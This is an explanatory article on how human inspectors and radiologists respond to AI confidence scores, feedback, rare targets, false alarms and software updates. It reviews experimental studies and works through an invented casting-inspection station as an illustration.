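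In the second experiment, the researchers told new participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also showed them the correct answer after each practice photograph. Most people could now recognise the problem, but they did not make good use of what they knew:

| What people learned about the AI | Right AI answers they did not switch to | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
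|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

The percentages in the middle column seem to include photographs on which people had already chosen the AI's answer, which makes them high. The differences between groups therefore matter more than the percentages themselves.

People who knew that their AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers than those in the first experiment who didn't know. But they also switched less often to its right answers, passing up 80.4% of them compared with 73.2%. The AI gave 21 right answers, so each person made about one and a half fewer useful switches. The gain in accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

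Participants with the underconfident AI trusted its answers less than participants with the calibrated AI did, and rejected more of its right answers. Someone who learns that an AI is right more often than its stated confidence implies should follow it more, not less. The researchers suggest that people may interpret a lack of confidence as a lack of skill.

Participants received the warning and the practice answers together, so the experiment cannot show which of them reduced trust. The researchers also matched the calibrated AI's confidence to its accuracy only on average. Even so, the result is a reason to correct a wrong number instead of warning inspectors about it. An inspector who is warned that the system is overconfident still doesn't know whether "81%" should be 70% or 4%.

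*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) found that overstating an AI's confidence can sometimes improve people's answers. By the switching formula, this should help only where the system is right more often than the person. Fregosi and colleagues warn that overstated confidence could increase reliance errors in demanding, high-stakes work. It also helps only while people believe the stated confidence, which they may stop doing once they see how often the system is right.

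### Learning from immediate feedback

People can quickly learn to correct for wrong confidence if they see the outcome every time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then gave them an AI's stated confidence and its answer about which colour had more dots. People judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only useful clue.

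The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. The typical confidence values in this table come from the settings the researchers used to generate the scores.

| Confidence pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
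| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. They had learned that a stated confidence of 50% was a bad sign from this AI.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Among people given reversed confidence, 44% were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. On average, these non-learners had stopped using the confidence but had not learned to reverse it.

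A change to an inspection screen could partly reverse the meaning of its numbers. Suppose the screen used to show the system's confidence in its call, and a new version shows the probability of a defect. For a casting that the system clears, a high number used to be reassuring and is now a warning. An inspector who missed the change would misinterpret the number on every casting the system cleared, taking a low probability of a defect for low confidence that the casting is sound.

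The task was also far easier than inspection because the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC was above 0.99, compared with 0.84 for the invented station's flags. A person who learned the best cut-off could have judged 97% of the AI's answers correctly. When confidence is less informative, individual outcomes would often mislead people about the pattern they are trying to learn.

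### A model of how people learn

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which each person has two changing quantities. Baseline trust, b, is the person's general tendency to believe the AI. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the stated confidence affects that belief. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c

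With b = 0 and w = 1, the person takes the stated confidence at face value. A lower b means the person is more sceptical at every level of confidence. A w of 0 means the person ignores the stated confidence, and a negative w means they trust the system less when it states higher confidence.

After seeing whether the AI was right, the person compares the outcome, g, with their estimate. Here g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The person then adjusts both quantities:

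error = g − v

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × log-odds of c

Someone with the overconfident AI might start with b = 0.6 and w = 0.6, close to the average starting values the researchers estimated. The AI then states 90% confidence, which has log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and is wrong. The estimated learning rates after a wrong answer in this group were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w.

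1. Before the outcome, the log-odds of v are 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.92, so the person thinks the AI is 87% likely to be right.
2. The AI is wrong, so the error is 0 − 0.87 = −0.87.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.6 + 0.46 × (−0.87) = 0.20.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.6 + 0.05 × (−0.87) × 2.20 = 0.50.
5. The next time the AI states 90%, the log-odds of v are 0.20 + 0.50 × 2.20 = 1.30, so the person thinks it is 79% likely to be right.

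One confident mistake therefore lowers the person's estimate from 87% to 79%. It also lowers their estimate for answers stated with 50% confidence, from 65% to 55%, because baseline trust affects every answer.

The learning rates depended on whether the AI was right or wrong. In the overconfident group, its wrong answers had more effect on baseline trust, while its right answers had much more effect on sensitivity. By the end, average baseline trust in this group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. With these values, a person would believe the AI only when it stated more than about 66% confidence, which is below the best cut-off of about 75%.

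In the model, non-learners in the reversed group had a learning rate for sensitivity of only 0.015 after a wrong answer, compared with 0.50 for those who learned. Learners and non-learners had similar learning rates for baseline trust. The model matched 75% of individual decisions, so it describes the general pattern better than any particular choice.

### Learning when nobody reveals the answer

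Without feedback, people may keep following an adviser that is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about science, logic and probability. In one of their experiments, an AI advised 420 students on five questions. It was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had already answered correctly and confidently.

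Some students saw the correct answer after each question. Of those who discussed the questions with the AI, 67% gave in to it on the fifth question if it had been right on the first four, and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Among students who weren't shown the correct answers, 38% gave in to the AI that had always been right and 48% to the one that had always been wrong, which was not a significant difference.

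In another version of the experiment, some students saw only a short message giving the AI's answer. This version is more relevant to inspection systems, which do not usually give reasons for their answers. With feedback, 25% accepted the fifth message after a perfect record and 6% after a record of errors. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

People may notice that an adviser is unreliable and still follow its advice. In another experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students rated the consistently wrong AI as wrong more often than the consistently right one. Yet the wrong AI persuaded 89% of them on the final question, against 90% for the right one. If inspectors say they have noticed a system's faults, a supervisor therefore cannot assume that they are correcting for those faults.

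People who get no feedback can sometimes use their own confidence to judge an adviser. If you are certain that a casting is cracked and the system clears it, you have good reason to trust the system less. Pescetelli and Yeung found evidence of this in an experiment where 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots (*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, 2018). Participants valued accurate and well-calibrated advisers even when they never saw the right answer.

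This method works only if the person and the adviser make their mistakes independently. If a person is right with probability p and an adviser with probability q, and there are only two possible answers, they agree with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If a person and an adviser are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of items. If the adviser instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the person, they agree on everything, although the adviser is no more accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people misjudged advisers in predictable ways when the advisers' errors were related to their own. Jones and colleagues removed agreement as a clue by having the AI agree with each student on half of the first four questions, whether the AI was always right or always wrong. This may explain why their students learned so little without feedback.

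If an inspector and a system both pass castings with pores behind thick metal, their agreement will make the system look more reliable than it is. The inspector's self-confidence may also have moved towards the system's stated confidence, as happened in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An overconfident system could therefore make an inspector more confident in the judgements they need to detect its errors.

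### What an inspector would find out at work

Feedback in a factory is often selective. Suppose the invented factory cuts open every casting the inspector rejects and ships the rest. In this illustration, an inspector who rejects castings with a high-confidence flag only when they also look defective will find that 93% of those rejected are defective. The inspector could conclude that 93% of all high-confidence flags are right, when the true figure is 61%. The inspector would also learn nothing about the high-confidence castings that looked sound, even though about a quarter of them are defective and they are the ones on which the label should change the inspector's decision.

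Even with complete feedback, an inspector could take a long time to notice a moderate error in the stated confidence. Suppose the screen showed 80% for the high-confidence flags, of which 61% are right. There would be an 18% chance that at least eight of the first ten flags were right, in which case the inspector would have no reason to doubt the number. Inspectors would learn even less from clear calls, because only about one in 940 is wrong and the mistake may never be discovered.

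The delay can be long in medicine. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed about 116,000 British women for 39 months after a mammogram. The initial screening found 876 of the group's 2,001 cancers. Another 336 were found between screenings and 789 at the next screening. When the researchers ran Google's mammography AI on the original images, it flagged about a quarter of these later cancers. If a radiologist had seen one of those flags and overridden it, the decision would have looked right for months or years.

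*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that seeing outcomes generally increased people's reliance on an AI over time, although the pattern differed when following the AI had made their answer worse. People who saw no outcomes showed neither trend. Practice without outcomes is therefore a poor way to teach inspectors how far to trust a system.

### When an update changes what the numbers mean

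Even an inspector who has learned what the confidence means may have to learn it again after a software update. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography system, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. Each version gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The published counts give these rates of cancer, including cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years of a clear result:

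| Risk score | Cancers per 1,000 examinations, version 1.7 | Cancers per 1,000 examinations, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 61 | 62 |

A radiologist who had learned what a score of 10 meant could have kept using that knowledge after this update, but one who had learned which kinds of cancer the old version tended to miss might have been wrong about the new one. Of the 200 women whose cancers were found after screening had missed them, the old version gave a 10 to 90 and the new version to 89, but only 66 got a 10 from both.

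The new version also agreed with more of the radiologists' false alarms. Among women they had recalled who turned out not to have cancer, 31% got a score of 10 from the new version, compared with 25% from the old one. A radiologist who judged the system by how often it agreed with them might therefore have trusted the new version more.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should design updates to fit the expectations users have built up about when a system is reliable. Users may not revise those expectations on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures.

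At the invented station, suppose an update makes the system label more flags high-confidence. It still flags the same 585 castings, but 300 of them are now high-confidence and only 80 of those are defective, so the share of high-confidence flags that are correct falls from 61% to 27%. When a flagged casting looks sound, the inspector still follows 60% of high-confidence flags and 10% of low-confidence ones. Among these castings, the inspector would catch about ten defects instead of nine, but would reject about 144 sound castings instead of 65, with nothing on the screen to explain the increase.

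The meaning of a score can also change even if the AI hasn't been updated. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The flag rates were so high that the researchers could see the problem without waiting for cancer outcomes, and they reset the threshold after about two weeks. A smaller shift would have been harder to see because the rates varied considerably from week to week.

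Imaging equipment may be one cause of such shifts. In the older British images, the same AI flagged 10.9% of examinations from a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% from an older model by the same manufacturer. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing software and settings varied across 498 UK machines, and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on AI systems, but it shows how many changes a radiologist would need to know about.

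The station's engineers should therefore recheck the confidence figures after any change to the software or the X-ray equipment, and correct the labels before inspectors see them. They could then have inspectors practise on archived X-rays with known outcomes, showing the answer after each decision. Li and Steyvers tested only one session of 50 trials, so inspectors might need to repeat the practice to remember what they learned.

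The practice castings should have the same mix of right and wrong flags as the production line. With 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence flags, about 15 of the high-confidence castings and one of the low-confidence ones should be defective. If half the castings in each group were defective, inspectors would learn from the session that the labels meant nothing.

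## Allowing for rare defects, false alarms and professional experience

Many participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers. They often saw a target in a third or half of the images, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Professional inspectors are better trained, but they see few defects and many false flags, and missing a defect can kill people.

Real targets can be extremely rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Airports add pictures of weapons and bombs to the X-rays of real bags, which increases the number of threats screeners see. Even so, only 1–2% of images contain explosives, real or simulated, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss airport-security research centre.

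### Why people miss more when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare, but their d′ did not change reliably. They could still tell targets from other items about as well, but they needed more evidence before they would report one. Researchers measure this leaning with the criterion, c:

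c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means the inspector leans towards answering "absent". At the invented station, the inspector working alone rejects 80% of defective castings and 10% of sound ones, so c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. If, for example, a long run of sound castings raised c to 0.72 without changing d′, the inspector would miss 37 of the 100 defective castings instead of 20, and reject about 370 sound ones instead of 990.

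The total number of mistakes would fall from 1,010 to about 410, so the inspector might seem to have improved. Whether the change is really an improvement depends on what each mistake costs. In signal detection theory, the criterion that keeps the total cost lowest is

best c = ln[(sound castings / defective castings) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the best c at the station is ln(99) / 2.12, or about 2.2, and the inspector would catch only about 14 of the 100 defects. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best c is 0, and the inspector would catch about 86. A supervisor who judges inspectors by their total number of mistakes therefore encourages them to pass defective castings.

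People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that they look at fewer objects in each image. A confidence label may make an inspector more willing to accept a flagged defect, but it cannot help with an unflagged one the inspector never looks at.

Training does not seem to prevent the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets,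 with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger ones. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The direction of the shift is much more certain, since it was consistent across very different tasks.

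### How screeners respond when most alarms are false

When defects are rare, most alarms are false, and people may stop responding to them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. CASRA studied it with 122 airport screeners, who looked for guns, knives and explosives in X-rays of cabin bags. A simulated detection system put a red frame around anything that might be explosive. CASRA compared three versions:

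| System | Explosives marked | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | About 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | About 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | About 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on about 30% of the alarms, roughly the share that were real. Picking 30% of the alarms at random would produce the same match, so it does not show whether screeners used the alarms well.

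The screeners acted on real alarms more often than on false ones, but with the typical system they ignored about half of the real alarms on bare explosives. Bare explosives are hard to recognise because they look like a harmless lump, without the wires and detonator of a complete bomb. Screeners would have caught more of them by acting on every alarm.

Screeners found complete bombs more easily, detecting 79–88% of them even with the version of the system that marked only 21% of explosives, and they were more confident in these decisions. They were less willing to act on alarms for bare explosives, even though they needed the system's help most with these.

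The one benefit of ignoring alarms was that it prevented unnecessary searches. The typical system raised an alarm on a fifth of harmless bags, but screeners cleared most of these, so they sent about as many harmless bags for a further search as they did with the other two systems.

The published rates imply that about 9% of the images contained explosives. CASRA gives a figure of 1–2% for real checkpoints. At that rate, only about 4–8% of the typical system's alarms would be correct, so screeners might ignore even more of them.

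In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested 100 screeners on detecting bombs hidden in laptops and other electrical devices. Some screeners saw the devices alone in trays, and others saw them inside packed bags, where bombs are harder to detect. In each condition, the system marked 12 of 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms.

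| Outcome | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms ignored | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms acted on | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked harmless images passed | 91% | 97% |

Screeners found about half of the bombs in trays and 40% of those in bags, although the system had marked 75% of each. The researchers conclude that screeners ignored too many alarms and relied too much on the system when it gave none.

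A simpler explanation is possible for the difference between trays and bags. Ignoring an alarm and missing an unmarked bomb both mean passing the item, and screeners passed more items of every kind when the devices were inside bags. They may have seen less that looked suspicious and become more inclined to answer "no bomb", without changing how much they trusted the system. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs, which might have been hard to find even without an aid.

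Both research teams recommend that screeners send every marked bag for a further search instead of judging the alarm themselves. CASRA advises this when fewer than half of the alarms are real, and considers it workable if the system marks about 5% of bags. The invented station's system flags 5.85% of castings. A compulsory second scan of all 585 flagged castings would cover the 90 that are defective and the 495 that are sound.

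These systems gave only yes/no marks. In the experiment with electrical devices, the researchers also told screeners the system's overall hit and false-alarm rates. The results therefore show how professionals respond to a system's general reliability, not to its stated confidence in a particular alarm.

Confidence labels might reduce the cry-wolf effect by separating the alarms that deserve a response from the many that do not. Suppose inspectors at the station matched the share of flags they acted on to the share that were real and, in the worst case, chose which flags to act on at random. Without labels, they would act on 90 of the 585 flags and catch 14 defects. With labels, they would match the share within each confidence group, acting on 61% of the high-confidence flags and 4% of the low-confidence ones. They would still act on 90 flags in total but would catch 43 defects.

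The labels would also make inspectors neglect the low-confidence flags more, so they would catch only one of the 20 defects among those flags, compared with three without labels. This calculation assumes that professionals respond to a displayed probability as they do to a rate they have experienced. None of the screener experiments tested that assumption.

### Marks in the wrong place

A false mark can also distract an inspector from a real target. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The system marked possible explosives, but screeners also had to find guns and knives. For every screener, it marked 48 of 64 bombs and made 32 false marks. One group saw the false marks only on harmless bags, another saw them only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image,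 and a third saw half of each.

In both groups that saw misplaced marks, the share of knives that screeners missed was about eight percentage points higher. Detection of guns, which are easier to see, was less affected, and screeners found 90–93% of the bombs in every group. The type of false mark did not significantly affect how much screeners said they trusted the system.

In the group that saw only misplaced marks, half of the 32 knives were in bags with a misplaced mark. If those bags accounted for the whole difference, a misplaced mark raised the chance of missing a knife by about 16 percentage points. Huegli and colleagues expect the effect to be larger at real checkpoints, because targets are rarer there than in their study, where 24% of images contained one.

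Screeners recognised many of the misplaced marks as false. They may have checked the red frame, correctly decided it did not show a bomb, and then stopped searching too soon. An inspector can therefore correctly reject a mark and still let a dangerous item through.

A confidence label can be accurate for a casting as a whole without being accurate for the spot the AI marks. Suppose that on 10 of the station's 70 defective castings with high-confidence flags, the mark is in the wrong place. "About 6 in 10" is still correct for the casting, but only 60 of the 115 marks, about half, point to a real defect. An inspector who finds nothing at the mark might pass the casting, as readers may have done with misplaced AI marks in the British breast-screening study. The station should therefore check the label against defects at the marked spot, and tell inspectors to search the rest of the casting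 even after rejecting a mark.

### Telling people how often the system is wrong

A station could also tell inspectors about the system's error rates before they start work. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 students who looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. Half the images contained a mine. A simulated aid was right on 83% of images at each of two settings:

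| Setting | False alarms on images without a mine | Mines missed |
|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 12% | 22% |
| High false-alarm rate | 24% | 10% |

Every student used both settings, but the researchers told only one group what false-alarm rate to expect. Students in that group trusted the aid more, and their own tendency to answer "mine" or "no mine" stayed about the same at both settings. Students in the other group reported mines more readily at the setting where the aid did so too.

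Knowing the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve detection. There was little to gain, because students were right on 81–82% of images with the aid and on 84% in their second block of trials without it.

The alarms were also correct much more often than they would be in most real searches. With a mine in half the images, 79% or 87% of alarms were real, depending on the setting. If only one image in 100 had contained a mine, about 4% or 6% would have been real. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people what share of alarms are real instead of the error rates.

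Information about accuracy may also stop people from following a system too readily. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. An algorithm's verdict shifted their criterion by 0.45 when they did not know its accuracy. In another experiment, people knew that the algorithm was 65% or 95% accurate, and it shifted their criterion by 0.16 or 0.25. Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

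People do not simply adopt the figure they hear, though. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which everyone used a system that was 75% reliable. Each person heard beforehand that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. After using it, those who had heard the correct figure underestimated its reliability, while those who had heard 90% gave more accurate estimates. People may remember a system's errors more vividly than its correct answers.

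### Feedback and under-used alarms

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found that feedback helped people make better use of a good system. They gave 80 students a mock quality-control task in which the length of vertical bars indicated whether a product was faulty. Half the products were faulty. Students worked first alone and then with one of two systems, which displayed "Sort out" or "Pass". All the students had feedback during training, but only half had it during the main task.

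| Condition | d′ of the system alone | Students' d′ without feedback | Students' d′ with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | – | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| With the weaker system | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| With the better system | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.48 |

Without feedback, students using the good system did not do significantly better than they had alone. With feedback, they followed the system more and performed nearly as well as it did. Students using the weak system did worse than they had alone, and feedback did not help them.

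Students trusted the weak system less than their own judgement but still followed some of its advice. This does not fit the idea that people follow a system only when they trust it more than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the system as a teammate, so they feel they should accept some of its advice and also contribute something themselves. However, the students gave only a single rating of their overall confidence. People may still compare their own confidence with the system's on individual items, as the experiments on switching suggest.

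A weak system can still help. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for a letter T among Ls, and boxes around possible targets helped them even when only half the boxes were correct. They could check a box by looking for a T inside it. The students in the quality-control task could not check the advice this way because the bars of good and faulty products overlapped in length.

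Feedback could cause a different problem when defects are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned the correct answer after every image, probably because the answer was nearly always that nothing was there. Immediate feedback on every casting during normal production might therefore make the station's inspectors more inclined to pass defective ones.

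Separate practice sessions should carry less risk. The session of 50 flagged castings suggested earlier would include about 16 defective ones, so it would resemble the bursts of frequent targets that helped people find rare targets. The station would still need to check how long the benefit lasts once inspectors return to castings that are nearly all sound.

### Evidence from factories and clinics

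The experiments by Senoner and colleagues come closest to testing displayed confidence with professional industrial inspectors. The Siemens workers made 9,600 assessments of circuit boards, and the radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays. But everyone saw the score, so the experiments tested the effect of adding a heatmap that highlighted the suspect area, not the effect of the score.

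| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI calls followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI calls overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With the heatmap, factory workers followed more of the AI's correct calls and overruled more of its wrong ones, without taking longer. A typical worker overruled about three correct calls, down from about 13. Radiologists also followed more correct calls but overruled slightly fewer wrong ones, perhaps because the heatmap made some of the AI's mistakes more convincing.

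The score may have been hard to use without a heatmap. Participants learned that anything below 90 was suspicious, but a score of 85 out of 100 looks reassuring. The researchers also did not tell them how accurate the AI was.

People without professional experience also benefited from the heatmap. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained online workers, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the professionals.

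Defects were also more common than in the workers' normal jobs. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that 14% of the images in both experiments contained a defect or lesion, which may have affected what participants expected to see.

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares security inspectors' decisions with a detection model's on 33,819 images, using an expert's review to decide who was right. The inspectors cleared 840 images that the model correctly rejected, and the model cleared 339 that the inspectors correctly rejected. The model also wrongly rejected 4,952 images, about four times as many as the inspectors did. The inspectors and the model could therefore correct some of each other's mistakes, but these counts don't show whether inspectors would accept the right corrections if they saw the model's confidence.

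None of the experiments discussed so far compared displayed confidence with a plain flag among professional inspectors of castings, welds, aircraft engines, medicines or railway track. Manufacturers may have run such comparisons privately. Avio Aero has published no figures on how accurately its operators judge AI flags. The closest evidence for the engineers at the invented station comes from an experiment on circuit boards, where defects were 14 times as common as among the station's castings.

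## Deciding which items inspectors see and when the confidence appears

Only about one in 25 of the invented station's low-confidence flags marks a real defect, so an inspector may be tempted to override them all. Whether that is sensible depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The seriousness of the mistakes also helps determine which castings an inspector needs to see, and whether seeing the confidence would change what happens to them.

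### The probability at which a flag needs action

Suppose a casting has a probability p of being defective. If the station passes it, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed defect. If the station treats it as defective, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions count as costless. Treating the casting as defective is therefore cheaper when

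p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless re-inspection at the station costs 200 and a missed defect costs 20,000, in any currency. The threshold is then 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. These costs, like the station's other figures, are illustrative.

A low-confidence flag is probably wrong, but the casting still needs re-inspection because it has a 4% chance of being defective. An inspector who overrode all 470 of these flags would avoid 450 needless re-inspections, saving 90,000, but would let 20 defective castings through at a cost of 400,000. Overriding them all would save money only if a missed defect cost less than 4,500.

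In the earlier example, the station sent castings for a second scan when the chance of a defect was above 20%, which implied that a miss cost only four times as much as a false alarm. With a threshold of 1%, both kinds of flag call for re-inspection, but the label can still help the station decide which castings to re-inspect first, or how thoroughly.

The inspector's own view of a casting can change whether it should be re-inspected, but only if the flag is low-confidence. A casting that looks sound but has a high-confidence flag still has a 26% chance of being defective, far above the threshold for re-inspection. If the flag is low-confidence, the chance is just under 1%, so passing the casting and re-inspecting it cost almost the same.

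The calculation also depends on the probability being correct for current production. If better casting methods cut the share of defective castings from 1% to 0.2%, a low-confidence flag would be right less than 1% of the time, and the station could save money by ignoring it.

### Before or after the inspector's own judgement

The station could show the confidence as soon as the image appears, after the inspector has recorded a judgement, or only when the inspector asks for it. It could also hide the confidence and use it only to decide who examines each casting.

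Showing the confidence immediately lets the inspector concentrate on suspicious castings from the start, but advice that comes first may also have more influence. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of customer reviews often changed nobody's opinion when people had already read the reviews, but had more influence when people saw the summaries first. Opinions about products have no correct answer, so this does not show which order leads to better decisions.

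People move towards an AI's answer even when they have their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants' answers with AI help were on average about halfway between their independent assessments and the AI's. Participants moved towards the AI's answer whether this made their own better or worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

Two experiments on mammograms compared the timing of AI marks more directly. In each, 20 people without medical training looked for cancers, which appeared in a tenth of the images. A red box correctly marked 60% of the cancers. For another 20%, the box was in the wrong place, and the remaining 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without cancer also had a box.

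In one experiment, the AI's boxes either appeared with the image or were available on request after people gave a first answer. When the boxes were optional, people requested them for only 34% of images, about as often when there was no cancer as when there was one. They missed 32% of cancers with optional boxes, compared with 26% when boxes appeared at once, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. An optional display may therefore leave inspectors without help on many of the items where they need it.

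In the other experiment, people always gave a first answer before seeing the AI's result, and could then change their answer. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the AI's boxes appeared immediately, and their false-alarm rate was not significantly different. Most of the benefit came from images with a box in the wrong place. When the box was correct, people who had answered first missed more cancers (11% against 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds.

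Some of that benefit may not be real, because people reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who overlooked a cancer and then changed their answer because of a misplaced box would have received credit for finding it. Overall d′ was also about the same with either timing. The boxes showed no confidence level, so the experiments did not test when to show one.

On average, the first answer took 1.3 seconds and the second took about half a second. At that rate, second answers would add nearly an hour and a half for all 10,000 of the station's castings, or about five minutes for only the 585 flagged ones. Professional inspectors might take longer to reconsider. They might also search less carefully the first time, since eye tracking suggests people examine less of an image when they know marks will follow.

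### Leaving confident cases to the system

If inspectors often override confident AI calls that are right, the station might do better by not asking them about those calls. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to decide which cases people should see and tested it on fact-checking. Online participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

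The method uses V(x), the share of correct answers people give when the screen shows a probability of x. An AI deciding alone would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer then follows these steps:

1. Show people the AI's probability for a range of cases and measure V(x).
2. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy at each value of x.
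3. Send people the cases on which they do better than the AI, and let the AI decide the rest.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

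The curve of V(x) bent upwards. This means that if half of a group of cases have a probability of 40% and half have 60%, people who see the exact figure for each case are right at least as often, on average, as people who see "50%" for every case. Agarwal and colleagues therefore concluded that people should see the AI's probability for every case they decide.

In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tested five arrangements:

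| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

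The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Letting it decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with showing people every prediction. Showing the probability on the remaining cases added 0.2 points, which was not significant. Showing three broad probabilities worked as well as showing exact ones, which supports using a few confidence bands at an inspection station.

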